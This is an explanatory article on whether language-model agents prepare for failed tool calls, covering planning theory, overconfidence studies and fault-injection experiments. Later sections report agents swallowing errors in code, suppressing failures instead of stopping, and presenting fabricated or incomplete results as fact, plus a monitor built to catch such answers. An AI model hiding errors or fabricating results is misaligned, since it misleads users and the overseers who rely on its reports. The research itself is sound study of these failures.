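# Do language model agents plan for their own actions failing?

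## What does it mean to plan for an action failing?

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, works on a task by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. Companies use agents to fix software, answer customers and run databases. The agents' actions depend on other systems, so they can fail when a server goes down, a password expires or a disk fills up halfway through a copy. Some human operators prepare for such failures by taking a backup, trying the command on a test copy and working out how to reverse it before they start. Others start right away and deal with problems as they come up. To find out which kind of operator an agent resembles, we first need to define what counts as an action failing and what counts as a plan for it.

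### The agent loop

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer table from an old database to a new one. The model only produces text, some of which is tool calls, meaning requests to run a query, a shell command or a file edit. A second program, called the harness, runs each call, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering* defines the harness as all the code, configuration and execution logic that isn't the model. Cloudflare, a company that hosts harnesses, says their usual jobs include building the prompt, running the tools, handling approvals and resuming after an interruption.

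The division between the model and the harness matters because either can provide a safeguard. If the harness copies the database before every session, the customers' data are safe, but this doesn't show whether the model would have planned to make a copy itself.

In the migration, the agent might read the structure of the old table, create a matching table in the new database, copy the rows across in batches, count the rows on both sides, point the company's website at the new database and delete the old table. It sees a result after each action, so it can react at every step. But nothing in the loop makes it think about the deletion while it is still copying.

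### Five ways an action goes wrong

The easiest failures to deal with are explicit ones, which come with an error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) describes a fault injection experiment, in which researchers deliberately make an agent's tools fail. Three of its faults return an error: a timeout, a tool that the system reports as unavailable, and a call that the tool rejects as if someone had renamed one of its parameters. In the fourth, the call succeeds but returns a value of the right type and shape with the wrong content, such as a number that is off by 20 to 60 percent or a list with one element missing.

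That last case is a silent failure. In the migration, the copy reports success even though every accented letter in the customers' names has turned into a question mark. Ordinary testing can miss silent failures for a long time. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) follows a single personal-assistant agent system in daily use. Although the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks, people looking at the output caught roughly 70% of its silent failures, and the checks "stayed green through most incidents". This is only one system, so the figure can't be taken as a general rate.

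*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) calls a failure silent when a wrong result passes without detection. Under this definition, a failure stops being silent as soon as somebody checks. For questions about foresight, it works better to call a failure silent when the tool's response gives no sign of it, because a check then counts as something the agent did about the failure.

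A timeout is hard to classify because the agent learns that something went wrong but not whether its action took effect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes the case where the server has started or even finished the work and only the reply is lost. If the agent resends the batch, some customers may appear twice in the new table, but if it moves on, they may be missing. Some services accept an idempotency key, an identifier that makes a repeated request count only once. The natural remedy is a read-back, a query after the write to see whether it took effect, but this can mislead because some systems return the old state for a while after a successful write.

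Another kind of failure is partial execution, where only some parts of a larger change take effect. According to the same paper, a service may return its ordinary success code along with partial data, so a half-finished change may or may not produce an error. The copy might stop at row 60,000 of 100,000, or the website might write to the new database while the billing system, which nobody mentioned, keeps writing to the old one.

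Irreversible damage is on the list because it limits what can be done afterwards, whereas the other four kinds concern the gap between what happened and what the agent learned about it. In the example of the mangled names, the agent can copy the rows again as long as the old table exists. Once it deletes that table, the company has lost its customers' names, even though the deletion itself succeeded.

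### One outcome or several

Researchers in automated planning, an old branch of artificial intelligence, have a precise vocabulary for all this. They start from states, each a full description of how things stand. Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning*, define a planning problem with a transition function

T: S × A → S

which takes a state and an action and gives exactly one next state. This is deterministic planning. Copying the rows leads to the state "all rows copied", and that is the end of it. A plan can then be a plain list of actions, complete before the first one starts, because nothing along the way can come as a surprise.

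Much of the testing of language models as planners has taken place in deterministic worlds. Aghzal and colleagues mark all four web and computer navigation tests in their table of benchmarks as deterministic. Some text games are exceptions. In one, the command to go down works only 75% of the time. A model can do very well on a deterministic benchmark without needing a fallback, so its score is almost no evidence of whether it plans for failure.

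For the other case, Geffner and Geffner (2018), in *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT*, write F(a, s) for the set of states that may follow when an agent takes action a in state s. In the migration:

F(copy, start) = {all rows copied, some rows copied, no rows copied}

A list of actions is no longer enough, because the right next step depends on which of the three states results. The agent needs a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state it may find itself in. A contingency is a provision the agent makes before an action in case the action fails, such as a backup, a fallback route or a planned check. In the formal model, it is the policy's entry for a state the agent is trying to avoid. Replanning means making a new plan after something has gone wrong, when the policy has no entry for the resulting state.

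Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues (2003), in *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, distinguish three kinds of plan by how far they guarantee reaching the goal. A weak plan has some chance of reaching it. For example, "copy the table, switch the website to the new one, delete the old one" works if every step succeeds. A strong plan reaches the goal whatever the outcomes of its actions. If the copy over the network fails, the agent exports the table to a file and loads it from there, assuming that the file route always works. A strong cyclic plan allows trial and error. The agent copies the table and compares the row counts, and if they differ, it empties the new table and copies again, moving on only when they match. At every point the plan can still finish, and when it finishes it has reached the goal, but there is no limit on how long this may take.

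The strong cyclic plan relies on an assumption called fairness, which means roughly that if the agent keeps taking the same action in the same state, every possible outcome eventually occurs. If each attempt succeeds independently with a fixed probability p above zero, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021) (FOND stands for fully observable nondeterministic) contrasts strong planning, which treats outcomes as adversarial, with strong cyclic planning, which treats them as fair. For tool calls, fairness more or less holds when a connection drops, but not when a password has expired, because every retry with that password will fail. An agent that keeps retrying with it appears to follow a strong cyclic plan, but it is in a loop that it cannot exit by retrying.

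The "fully observable" model also assumes that the agent sees which outcome occurred, which isn't the case when failures are silent or outcomes are ambiguous. Contingent planning handles these cases by adding sensing actions, which *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) defines as actions that reveal the truth of certain facts without changing the state. Counting the rows in the new table is a sensing action. Some contingent planners work out a whole tree of "if this, then that" branches before they start. Others plan using assumed values for the unknown facts and replan when an observation contradicts them.

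### When replanning is enough

The history of planning research suggests that an agent can perform well without contingency plans. In 2004, a program called FF-Replan won the first international competition for planning under uncertainty, beating planners that reasoned explicitly about probabilities. Its own inventors wrote of its "strawman nature". Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, explain that the program kept only the most likely outcome of each action, discarded the probabilities, and gave the resulting deterministic problem to a fast classical planner. It followed the plan until it reached an unexpected state, then planned again from there.

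The reason was that several of the problems had no dead ends, which are states from which the goal can no longer be reached. In these problems, a robot stacks blocks and sometimes drops one, but the block lands on the table and the robot can pick it up again. Some route to the goal always remains, and if outcomes are fair, the route eventually works. However, *Online Replanning in Belief Space for Partially Observable Task and Motion Problems* (2019) describes a robot that finds a valid plan every time it replans but never reaches the goal, because each new plan throws away the progress of the last. If replanning keeps some of that progress, and actions always have a positive chance of success, the robot reaches its goal with probability 1.

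Planning as if actions will not fail works much less well when a failure can lead to a dead end, as two versions of a problem from the 2004 competition show. In the first, a car drives to a destination and may get a flat tyre on the way. There are two routes, and only one has spare tyres along it. A flat tyre with no spare is a dead end. In the second version, the driver can also telephone for a spare, at a penalty. Yoon and colleagues report results for the winning program and for a later variant, which treated each possible outcome of an action as a separate action it could choose. Both reached the goal in all 30 trials with the telephone, but in only 7 of 30 without it, while a rival planner succeeded in all 30 without it. The winning program had deleted the flat tyre from its model. The later variant had kept it, but could always plan on the version of "drive" in which the tyre holds.

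*Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (Little and Thiebaux, 2007) worked out when this sort of planner must lose. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (treszkai, 2018) explains their conditions in plain language: there has to be more than one route to the goal, the agent's own choice has to affect which route it takes, and one choice has to carry a higher risk of a dead end than another, although both could still succeed. Their example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the person calls out, passers-by will certainly put the ladder back. Climbing down alone is shorter but has a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome treats the climb as safe and chooses it, and it cannot replan after a fatal fall.

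Where there are no dead ends, replanning wastes effort at worst. *POrTAL* (2025) gives the example of a robot looking for a cup that is probably on the desk but may be on the kitchen table. A planner in the style of FF-Replan goes to the desk first and goes back to the table if the cup isn't there, although it could have checked the table on the way with little extra effort.

Something similar happens with language models. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of agent. One fills in unknown facts with guesses, plans all the way to the goal and repairs the plan when the environment rejects an action. The other plans only on what it has observed. They succeeded about equally often, largely because a rejected move used up one of a limited number of attempts but did no lasting damage. The guessing agents had many more failed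 attempts, but in one test, where they were given statistical hints about the layout of the rooms, they needed around 40% fewer model calls. More tellingly, when a model wrote out the problem for a classical planner, it treated a hint such as "86% of the time" nearly as a fact, as the first version of FF-Replan did by design.

A planner or an agent with no foresight can score very well on a test with few avoidable dead ends. On the tyre problems of the 2006 competition, a later variant of FF-Replan succeeded in 82% of trials, which surprised its inventors. When they looked more closely, they found that many of the problems needed no careful choice of route, and that on the rest the program seemed to have been lucky with its tyres.

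### Looking before the irreversible step

A planner that discovers an avoidable dead end only by reaching it can no longer reach its goal. Geffner and Geffner point out that a planner that searches through the possibilities before acting can back out of a bad choice and try another, so the mistake wastes only some computation.

*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) gives two numerical examples. In the first, a direct path to the goal takes 10 time steps and crosses ice. Half the time the agent falls through and stays stuck until the episode ends at step 50. The direct path therefore takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps on average, so a detour that takes 20 is better. A planner can miss this if it considers only one predicted outcome, or if it scores a plan by how near it ends to the goal, since an agent under the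 ice may be near the goal.

The second example has two doors, each on its own 10-step path to the goal, and one of them is locked at random. A wrong guess adds 8 steps, so guessing takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 18 = 14 steps on average. A switch 2 steps out of the way shows which door is open, and checking it first takes 12 steps in total. The detour wastes 2 steps for a planner that must write down one fixed sequence of actions, because its later actions can't depend on what the switch shows.

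Chowdhury and colleagues prove that allowing a plan to branch improves its expected time only if the agent observes something, before the irreversible outcome, that changes its best continuation. This result matters well beyond robots. In their simulations with a perfect model of the world, branching raised success on the locked-door task from 59% to 87%. The branching agent visited the switch in 73.5% of episodes, while the non-branching agent never did. On the ice, which gives no warning, branching added nothing, and both planners reached the goal every time. Because the locked door is reversible, the experiment shows the value of looking first, but the claim about irreversible outcomes rests on the proof. With a learned model, branching raised success on the locked-door task less, from 59% to 71%.

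In the migration, the agent needs to compare the names in the two tables before the deletion, when the result can still change what it does next, because the deletion also removes what it would compare against. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) uses the term "belief dead-end" for a related problem, a state of knowledge from which the agent can no longer reach the goal and know that it has done so.

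A backup adds an action, "restore", that lets the agent recover from a state that had no way out, much as the telephone did for the car. Unlike a check, it gives the agent no new information about the copy. Neither a check nor a backup is always available. *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (2011) describes domains in which every relevant action may lead to an unrecoverable state, so no plan can guarantee success. In such domains, the agent can only weigh the risk against the effort of reducing it.

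### What preparation is worth

Suppose the migration takes ten steps, and each works 98% of the time, independently of the others. All ten work with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. At least one step fails in nearly one migration in five, even though each step is unlikely to fail.

If the agent can retry each step once, a step fails only if both attempts fail, which has probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. Ten such steps all succeed with probability 0.9996¹⁰, or about 99.6%, compared with 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, without retries. The agent gets this improvement by reacting to failures, without having to anticipate them.

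This calculation generously assumes that the agent notices each failure, that repeating the action does no harm, and that the second attempt is independent of the first. If half of all failures are like the expired password, where the retry fails too, the job's success rate drops to about 90%. If instead one of the ten steps is a deletion that destroys something irreplaceable when it goes wrong, a retry can't help with that step. The whole job then succeeds at most 97.6% of the time (0.98 × 0.9996⁹), and almost all the remaining risk comes from the deletion.

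Preparation is worthwhile in that case. If the deletion has a 2% chance of destroying data that would take 30 hours to rebuild, the expected loss is 0.02 × 30 hours, or 36 minutes. A one-minute backup that works and can be restored instantly avoids that loss, for a net gain of 35 minutes. If restoring takes two hours, the backup still saves about 34 minutes, before subtracting the minute spent making it. With instant restoring, the backup would be worth making at any chance of data loss above 1 in 1,800.

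The same calculation can also show that a backup isn't worth making. If an action has a 2% chance of losing ten minutes' work, the expected loss is 12 seconds, so an agent that skips a one-minute backup has made no mistake. A missing contingency plan therefore counts against an agent only if the plan was worth having, and experimenters have to design tasks where it is.

### Where a contingency would show

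Nobody can observe an agent's intentions directly, but a contingency can leave traces, for example in a written plan. A line such as "if the row counts differ, stop and keep the old table" is evidence of foresight, but fairly weak evidence. Models were trained on many careful migration guides, so a plan may mention backups because such guides usually do, and the agent may never act on what it wrote. The absence of such a line doesn't prove much either, since an agent that chooses one action at a time may not write a plan.

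Actions before the risky step are better evidence that an agent planned for failure. Before deleting the old table, for example, the agent might export it, compare a sample of names, and perhaps test that the export restores. These actions take time and change the environment. An observer still has to rule out that the user asked for them or that the harness did them automatically.

An agent's behaviour after a failure is the easiest thing to record but the least informative about whether it planned for that failure. The agent may read the error, retry, switch to another tool and finish the job skilfully without having prepared for any of it. FF-Replan, for example, recovered skilfully whenever recovery was possible, though it had prepared for nothing. The one revealing case is an agent that recovers by restoring a backup. The evidence of foresight is then the earlier step of making the backup,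 which will appear in the log if the agent made it itself.

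## Do agents expect to fail before they start?

In three recent studies, researchers asked models before they began a task how likely they were to complete it, then compared the answers with how often the models succeeded. Every model was overconfident, although nearly all expected to fail some of the time.

### Estimates before the first action

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that require changing an average of 107 lines across about four files. For each task, a second agent built on the same model read the problem and looked through the code, but could not run or change anything. It then estimated the chance that the first agent would succeed.

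In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models for quicker estimates. Each model saw only the text of a task and had to reply with a single number before attempting the task by typing commands in a terminal. One model, GLM-5.2, is among the strongest whose weights anyone can download, and the other two are small enough to run on a consumer device. The tasks came from two benchmarks, TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, and each model attempted each task up to 32 times.

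Both studies report how much predicted success exceeded actual success. The same figures also show how much failure the models expected, which is more useful for judging their foresight.

| Tasks | Model | Attempts that failed | Failures the model expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.2-Codex | 65% | 30% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 1% |
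| TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 27% | 14% |
| TBLite | Tmax-9B | 45% | 23% |
| TBLite | Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 20% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 38% | 23% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tmax-9B | 69% | 45% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.5-9B | 78% | 37% |

Gemini 3 Pro expected almost no failures. The others expected between a third and two thirds of the failures they went on to have.

The gap between predicted and true success can make a strong model look more self-aware than it is. On the terminal tasks, the gap runs from 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 on TBLite to 41 for Qwen3.5-9B on Terminal-Bench 2.1. But GLM-5.2 fails only 27% of the time on TBLite, so its gap there cannot exceed 27 points. GLM-5.2 and Tmax-9B both expected about half of their failures on TBLite, even though their gaps were 13 and 22 points. In October 2026, the best systems on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard succeeded 87.4%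 of the time, so a system that good would be only about 13 points overconfident even if it predicted success on every task.

To prepare, an agent also needs to know which tasks are risky. A common measure is the probability that a model gives a higher estimated chance of success to a task it solves than to one it fails. Random guessing scores 0.5. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, estimates made before starting scored 0.64 for Claude, 0.62 for GPT and 0.53 for Gemini. With only 100 tasks, the margins of error for Claude and GPT both extend down to about 0.5. Individual estimates can be very wrong. Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 88% chance of solving one task, then failed all 32 attempts.

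Occasionally a model predicts exactly what will go wrong. In one task involving a web browser's dark-mode setting, a GPT, Claude or Gemini agent estimated a 45% chance that the patch would succeed. It said the biggest risk was not knowing the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software the browser is built on, without looking it up. The patch failed. However, this agent's only job was to assess the task, and the agent writing the patch never received the warning.

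### When failure costs money

A model might state high odds of success out of habit and still act cautiously. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this by offering models contracts for short programming tasks. In each trial, a model saw nine contracts, one after another. It earned $1 for each task it solved, lost $1 for each one it failed, and could decline any contract for free. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model had an even chance of being able to solve each one.

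An agent earns $1 if it accepts a contract and succeeds, and loses $1 if it fails. If p is the chance of success, accepting earns 2p − 1 dollars on average, so an agent that only cares about its average profit should accept whenever p is above one half. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of p, with some extra caution, but they did badly because those estimates were too high.

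Some models learned from their losses. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits had risen. Its stated estimates fell much less than its acceptance rate. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made a profit of about zero. Barkan and colleagues had to switch off the models' hidden reasoning in this experiment, because a model could otherwise have solved the task privately before giving its estimate. The models might have made better choices with hidden reasoning on.

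If an agent's choices follow its estimates, then an agent that underestimates the chance of failure will also underestimate the value of preparing for it. But the error has to be large to change the decision. In the migration example, a one-minute backup guards against a 2% chance of losing 30 hours of work. An agent that put the risk ten times too low, at 0.2%, would still expect the backup to save 3.6 minutes on average. Many of the models in the table predict half the true number of failures, but an error of that size doesn't justify skipping the backup. An agent that does skip it either puts the risk near zero or hasn't considered it.

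### Estimates during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents become more realistic as they work. They asked ten models for a new estimate after every tool call on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier relative of SWE-bench Pro. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the rest.

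Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend. The average estimated chance of success for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at the three-quarter mark, below its true success rate of 27%. However, the estimates fell about as much on tasks that ended well as on tasks that ended badly, so a falling estimate was of little use for predicting failure. The wording of the prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Kaddour and colleagues told the assessing agent to look for signs of confusion, while Barkan and colleagues asked for the chance of finishing within a budget of 70 tool calls. The two studies also used different models and tasks.

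In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini's average estimate of the chance of success was 99% before the work started. Once a patch was complete, GPT agents assessing it gave it a 73% chance of being correct, Gemini agents 77% and Claude agents 61%. The study's most striking contrast, a prediction of 77% against a success rate of 22%, comes from these later assessments.

The researchers then told the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate, instead of asking it whether the patch was correct. The average estimates fell to 61%, 62% and 47%, closer to the actual success rates than with any other method they tried, but still at least 20 points too high. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave an incorrect one-line fix an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would leave the new field out of its output, and gave the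 fix a 25% chance.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from better judgement. For GPT, the new instruction lowered the estimates by about the same amount on good patches and bad ones, so the model got no better at telling them apart. A simple statistical correction of its original estimates worked far better. Gemini and Claude did lower their estimates more on the bad patches, but the difference could be due to chance.

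The main limitation for studying planning is that the bug-hunting agent examines work that already exists. It would be more informative to ask an agent, before its first command, what could go wrong, and then see whether it acts on the answer. None of the three studies did this.

### Why a wrong estimate says little about single steps

These figures don't show that agents assume each of their actions will work, because an agent can fix many of its failures and still usually fail at a long job. Suppose a job has 20 steps, each step fails 10% of the time, and the agent fixes half of the failures. Each step then ends well with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and the whole job succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

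An agent could also know exactly how often steps fail but believe it can fix 82% of the failures. It would then estimate its chance of success at 1 − 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.982 for each step and 0.982²⁰, or about 70%, for the whole job. Its actual and estimated success rates would be almost the same as GPT-5.2-Codex's, which were 35% and, on average before starting, 70%. Yet this imaginary agent expects an average of two steps to fail in each job, and is wrong only about how many of those failures it will fix.

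Another agent could arrive at the same 70% without considering recovery, by assuming that 1.8% of steps go wrong. A single number for the whole task doesn't distinguish the two agents, although only the first has any reason to plan a fallback.

Another problem with using coding benchmarks for this purpose is that they count a task as solved if the finished program passes a set of tests. An agent can read files, edit them and run commands without error and still fail because its solution is wrong. An agent's overconfidence on these tasks may therefore be mostly about its programming skill and have little to do with whether it expects a command to time out or a disk to fill up.

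Good estimates wouldn't prove much either. An agent could correctly give itself a 35% chance, start anyway and prepare nothing.

### Plans built on guesses

Plans show an agent's expectations in more detail than estimates do because they set out individual steps. In the comparison of guessing and cautious agents described earlier, Huang and colleagues used two small text worlds. In Coin Collector, an agent has to fetch a coin from one of nine rooms. It knows which room it is in and which room holds the coin, but not how the rooms connect. In some runs it also receives ten statistics about the layout, for instance that room 3 lies directly west of room 8 in 83% of cases. ALFWorld is a household with five rooms, where a typical task is to put a pair of slippers in the hall cabinet. The agent doesn't know where anything is, so it has to rely on common sense about where people keep slippers.

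The researchers told the "aggressive" planner to infer whatever was missing and write a complete plan to the goal. They told the "conservative" planner to assume nothing and, where it couldn't find a way to the goal, to aim for something nearer, such as an unexplored room. In a third version, the prompt offered both options and the model chose. For Coin Collector, the table gives the average number of failed attempts per problem, followed by the average number of calls to the model.

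| Model | Aggressive, no statistics | Aggressive, with statistics | Conservative | Free choice, with statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | 3.1 / 4.1 | 1.5 / 2.5 | 0.0 / 4.2 | 1.3 / 2.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 2.7 / 3.7 | 1.5 / 2.5 | 0.1 / 4.4 | 1.5 / 2.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.6 / 3.6 | 1.6 / 2.6 | 0.0 / 4.5 | 1.4 / 2.5 |

Without statistics, guessing wasn't worthwhile, because it led to about three failed attempts per problem and saved less than one call to the model. With statistics, it led to about one and a half failed attempts and saved around two calls. The pattern was similar in ALFWorld, where Qwen's aggressive planner averaged 2.7 failed attempts and 3.7 calls, while its conservative planner averaged 0.1 failed attempts and 5.9 calls.

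The free-choice version comes closest to showing the models' own inclination, because in the aggressive and conservative versions they were told to be bold or careful. When they had statistics, all three models performed almost exactly like the aggressive planner. Without statistics, DeepSeek and Qwen fell between the aggressive and conservative results, with about 1.1 failed attempts, while Gemini was closer to the aggressive result, with 2.2.

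Since a rejected move did no lasting damage, guessing was a reasonable choice in this world. The result doesn't show whether the models would also have guessed if a wrong move had locked them in.

The finding that models treat probabilities nearly as facts comes from runs in which they described each problem in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, and a conventional planning program solved it. The format partly explains the finding, since these descriptions could not express "83%" and the models were told to fill every gap. The models still used the numbers, relying much more on high percentages than on low ones.

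More worryingly, models sometimes followed the statistics instead of what they had already seen. Gemini-3-Flash contradicted known facts 0.79 times per problem with the statistics and 0.47 times without them. In some cases it added a likely connection after observing that it wasn't there. The statistics were accurate, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage misleading ones would do.

The experiment tests hidden facts, not unreliable actions. Moves in both worlds are deterministic, so walking through a door that exists always works, and a plan fails only when the agent is wrong about the house. In the migration, the equivalent would be wrongly assuming that the old table has a column for email addresses, whereas a copy that may stop halfway would be an unreliable action. The planners also had to answer with a plain list of actions, so a model that suspected a door might be missing could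 not include an alternative route.

### Fallback steps in written plans

Many agents write a plan in ordinary language before they start, so it should be possible to count how many plans include a fallback or a way to undo a step. Published counts of fallback steps that agents wrote without being asked are hard to find and may not exist.

The existing work consists of advice and prompts. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a design guide, recommends including branches such as "If Tool A fails, attempt Tool B" in the initial plan, so that the agent can switch tools without replanning. *PIVOT* (2026) uses a prompt that requires an agent to write a plan, including what to do in case of failure, before it uses any tools.

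People who write prompts telling agents to include a fallback in their plans presumably think that agents need the instruction. But if the prompt requires a fallback, finding one in the plan isn't evidence that the agent would have included it unprompted.

### Error handling in scripts

Code offers more evidence, because programmers can write down in advance what should happen if an action fails. In many programming languages they do this with a try/catch block, which runs a second piece of code if the action raises an error, called an exception, so that the program doesn't stop. Models write a lot of these contingencies. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) joked that models are "mortally terrified of exceptions".

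Code written to handle a failure can hide it from the rest of the program. A post on the forum LessWrong, *beware llms pathological guardrailing*, gives an example in the style of model-written code. A function looks up a number in a database, and if the lookup fails, it logs a warning and returns 0. The rest of the program gets the same 0 whether the database contains a 0 or the connection dropped. If the number is a price, the shop may charge customers nothing.

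The code does allow for failure, but it hides the error when one occurs. In the migration, an agent might write a script that copies customers one at a time, skips any row that causes an error and prints "done" at the end. The agent would then see "done" even though 300 customers were missing. The LessWrong post attributes such code to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models are rewarded for results, because code that hides an error is less likely to crash or fail a test. That is plausible, but the post offers no measurements.

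Larger studies show that the pattern exists, but not that it is typical. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran automatic checks on 302,600 code changes written by five AI assistants. They found 41,374 cases of overly broad error handling, where the code catches every kind of error, not just the ones its author had in mind. These cases made up 8.5% of all the problems they found. But at least 85% of each assistant's changes introduced no problem of any kind, including this one. Broad error handling also doesn't always hide the error, and human programmers write it too.

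Even when the error handling looks sensible, often nobody has tested whether it works. Moran (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, examined 4,882 sets of changes that coding agents had submitted to software projects. Error handling was the most consistently under-tested kind of code in them. In the worst cases, the tests never ran 86% of it in Java and 81% in Python.

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) confirmed 547 safety failures among problems reported by users of coding tools. They write that agents often suppress errors when they can't complete a task, rather than stopping safely. People mostly report things that went wrong, so these reports don't show how often agents handle errors well.

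The studies by Liu and colleagues and by Moran cover code that agents added to a project for later use. They don't include the short scripts that an agent writes to do its own work and then throws away. Those scripts would be better evidence of whether an agent plans for its own actions failing, and a swallowed error in one would mislead the agent itself.

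## Do agents notice a failed tool call and find another way?

An agent without a backup plan may still finish its task if it notices that a tool call has failed and finds another way. Fault-injection experiments test how well agents do this. They measure reactions rather than planning, but they show how much an agent loses by not planning. If agents caught and repaired every failure, they would need backup plans only for steps that can do irreversible damage.

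### Noticing that something went wrong

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* tested six models on 24 tasks in simulated software, including a file system, a travel booking service and a trading platform. Most of the 1,920 trials contained a single fault. Another language model read the affected call, its result and the agent's next words, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge didn't know which trials contained a fault. It agreed with a human on 86% of the 92 trials that both assessed.

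Agents treated an explicit error as a problem 91.3% of the time, but a plausible wrong value only 58.8% of the time. They also reported a problem after 26.8% of calls that had worked. If they raise false alarms at the same rate when there is a fault, they actually detected about 88% of the errors and 44% of the wrong values.

Whether agents noticed an error depended on whether there was an error message to read, and hardly at all on the kind of error. They noticed timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters at rates between 91.2% and 91.6%, although each calls for a different response.

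To notice a wrong value, an agent has to compare it with something. A fuel level can't be higher than the tank's capacity, and a list shouldn't be shorter than it was a moment ago. But some of the altered numbers were off by only 20%, so even a careful agent might have missed a few. In the migration example, suppose a tool reports that the new table has 80,000 rows. The agent can only tell this is wrong if it has already counted the old table and found 100,000. Catching a silent failure may therefore depend on what the agent did beforehand.

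Asking for more care didn't help. In a further set of trials, two Claude models noticed 59.6% of wrong values when a line in their prompt told them to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, and 60.6% without that line.

The study also measured recovery by checking whether the simulated software ended up in the same state as in a run without a fault. This measure is noisy, because two fault-free runs by the same model on the same task matched only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout, a renamed parameter or a wrong value, the match rate was about 60%, which is within normal variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%.

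Agents missed many of the wrong values, but these did little harm by a measure that ignores what the agent told the user. An agent that reads a wrong bank balance and reports it to the user counts as having recovered, because it has changed nothing in the bank's records.

### Confident wrong answers

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, examined the answers agents gave when their tools failed. The agents worked with real files and databases and a small web server, on 30 tasks with known answers. Each task had a backup route to the answer. The researchers injected nine kinds of fault and sorted the final answers into three groups. Two of the groups were fabricated answers, which state a wrong or unsupported result as fact, and honest failures, which say that the data are unavailable or give no result. The table covers 2,100 runs.

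| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 recovered about equally often, but when they didn't get the right answer, Claude gave a fabricated answer about half the time and DeepSeek about one time in six.

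Agents didn't always invent the answers described as "fabricated". In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added those rows correctly but didn't notice that the others were missing, so it reported $32,000 as the total revenue "across all rows" when the true figure was $48,750.

Agents fabricated answers most often when data was incomplete, doing so in 38.3% of runs. The true effect is probably larger, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred. When the system refused permission to read a file, agents fabricated an answer in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%.

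Kaynar and colleagues then tested whether the returned data caused the fabrication by interrupting the same call at the same point and varying only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs after incomplete data, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after a refusal. DeepSeek's rate was 25% after incomplete data and zero after a refusal, while Llama-3.1-8B's rates were 37% and 33%. Much of Llama's fabrication therefore depended little on what the tool returned.

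The researchers call this "silent ingestion", meaning the agent accepts bad data the first time it sees them and builds on them. They cite as evidence that in 91% of runs with incomplete or garbled data, the agent repeated the call at most once. This isn't very convincing by itself, because the fault was permanent. Repeating the call would have returned the same bad data, so the agent needed to compare the data with another source. The experiment with different responses is much better evidence.

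They also built a monitor to catch such answers. After an error appears, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews each step and can send the agent a correction. Before the agent submits its final answer, ordinary code checks whether the main figures appear in any tool's output, and recalculates totals, averages and counts from the rows the agent received. If the answer fails a check, the agent can revise it once. An earlier version, which only asked a model whether the answer was made up, rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

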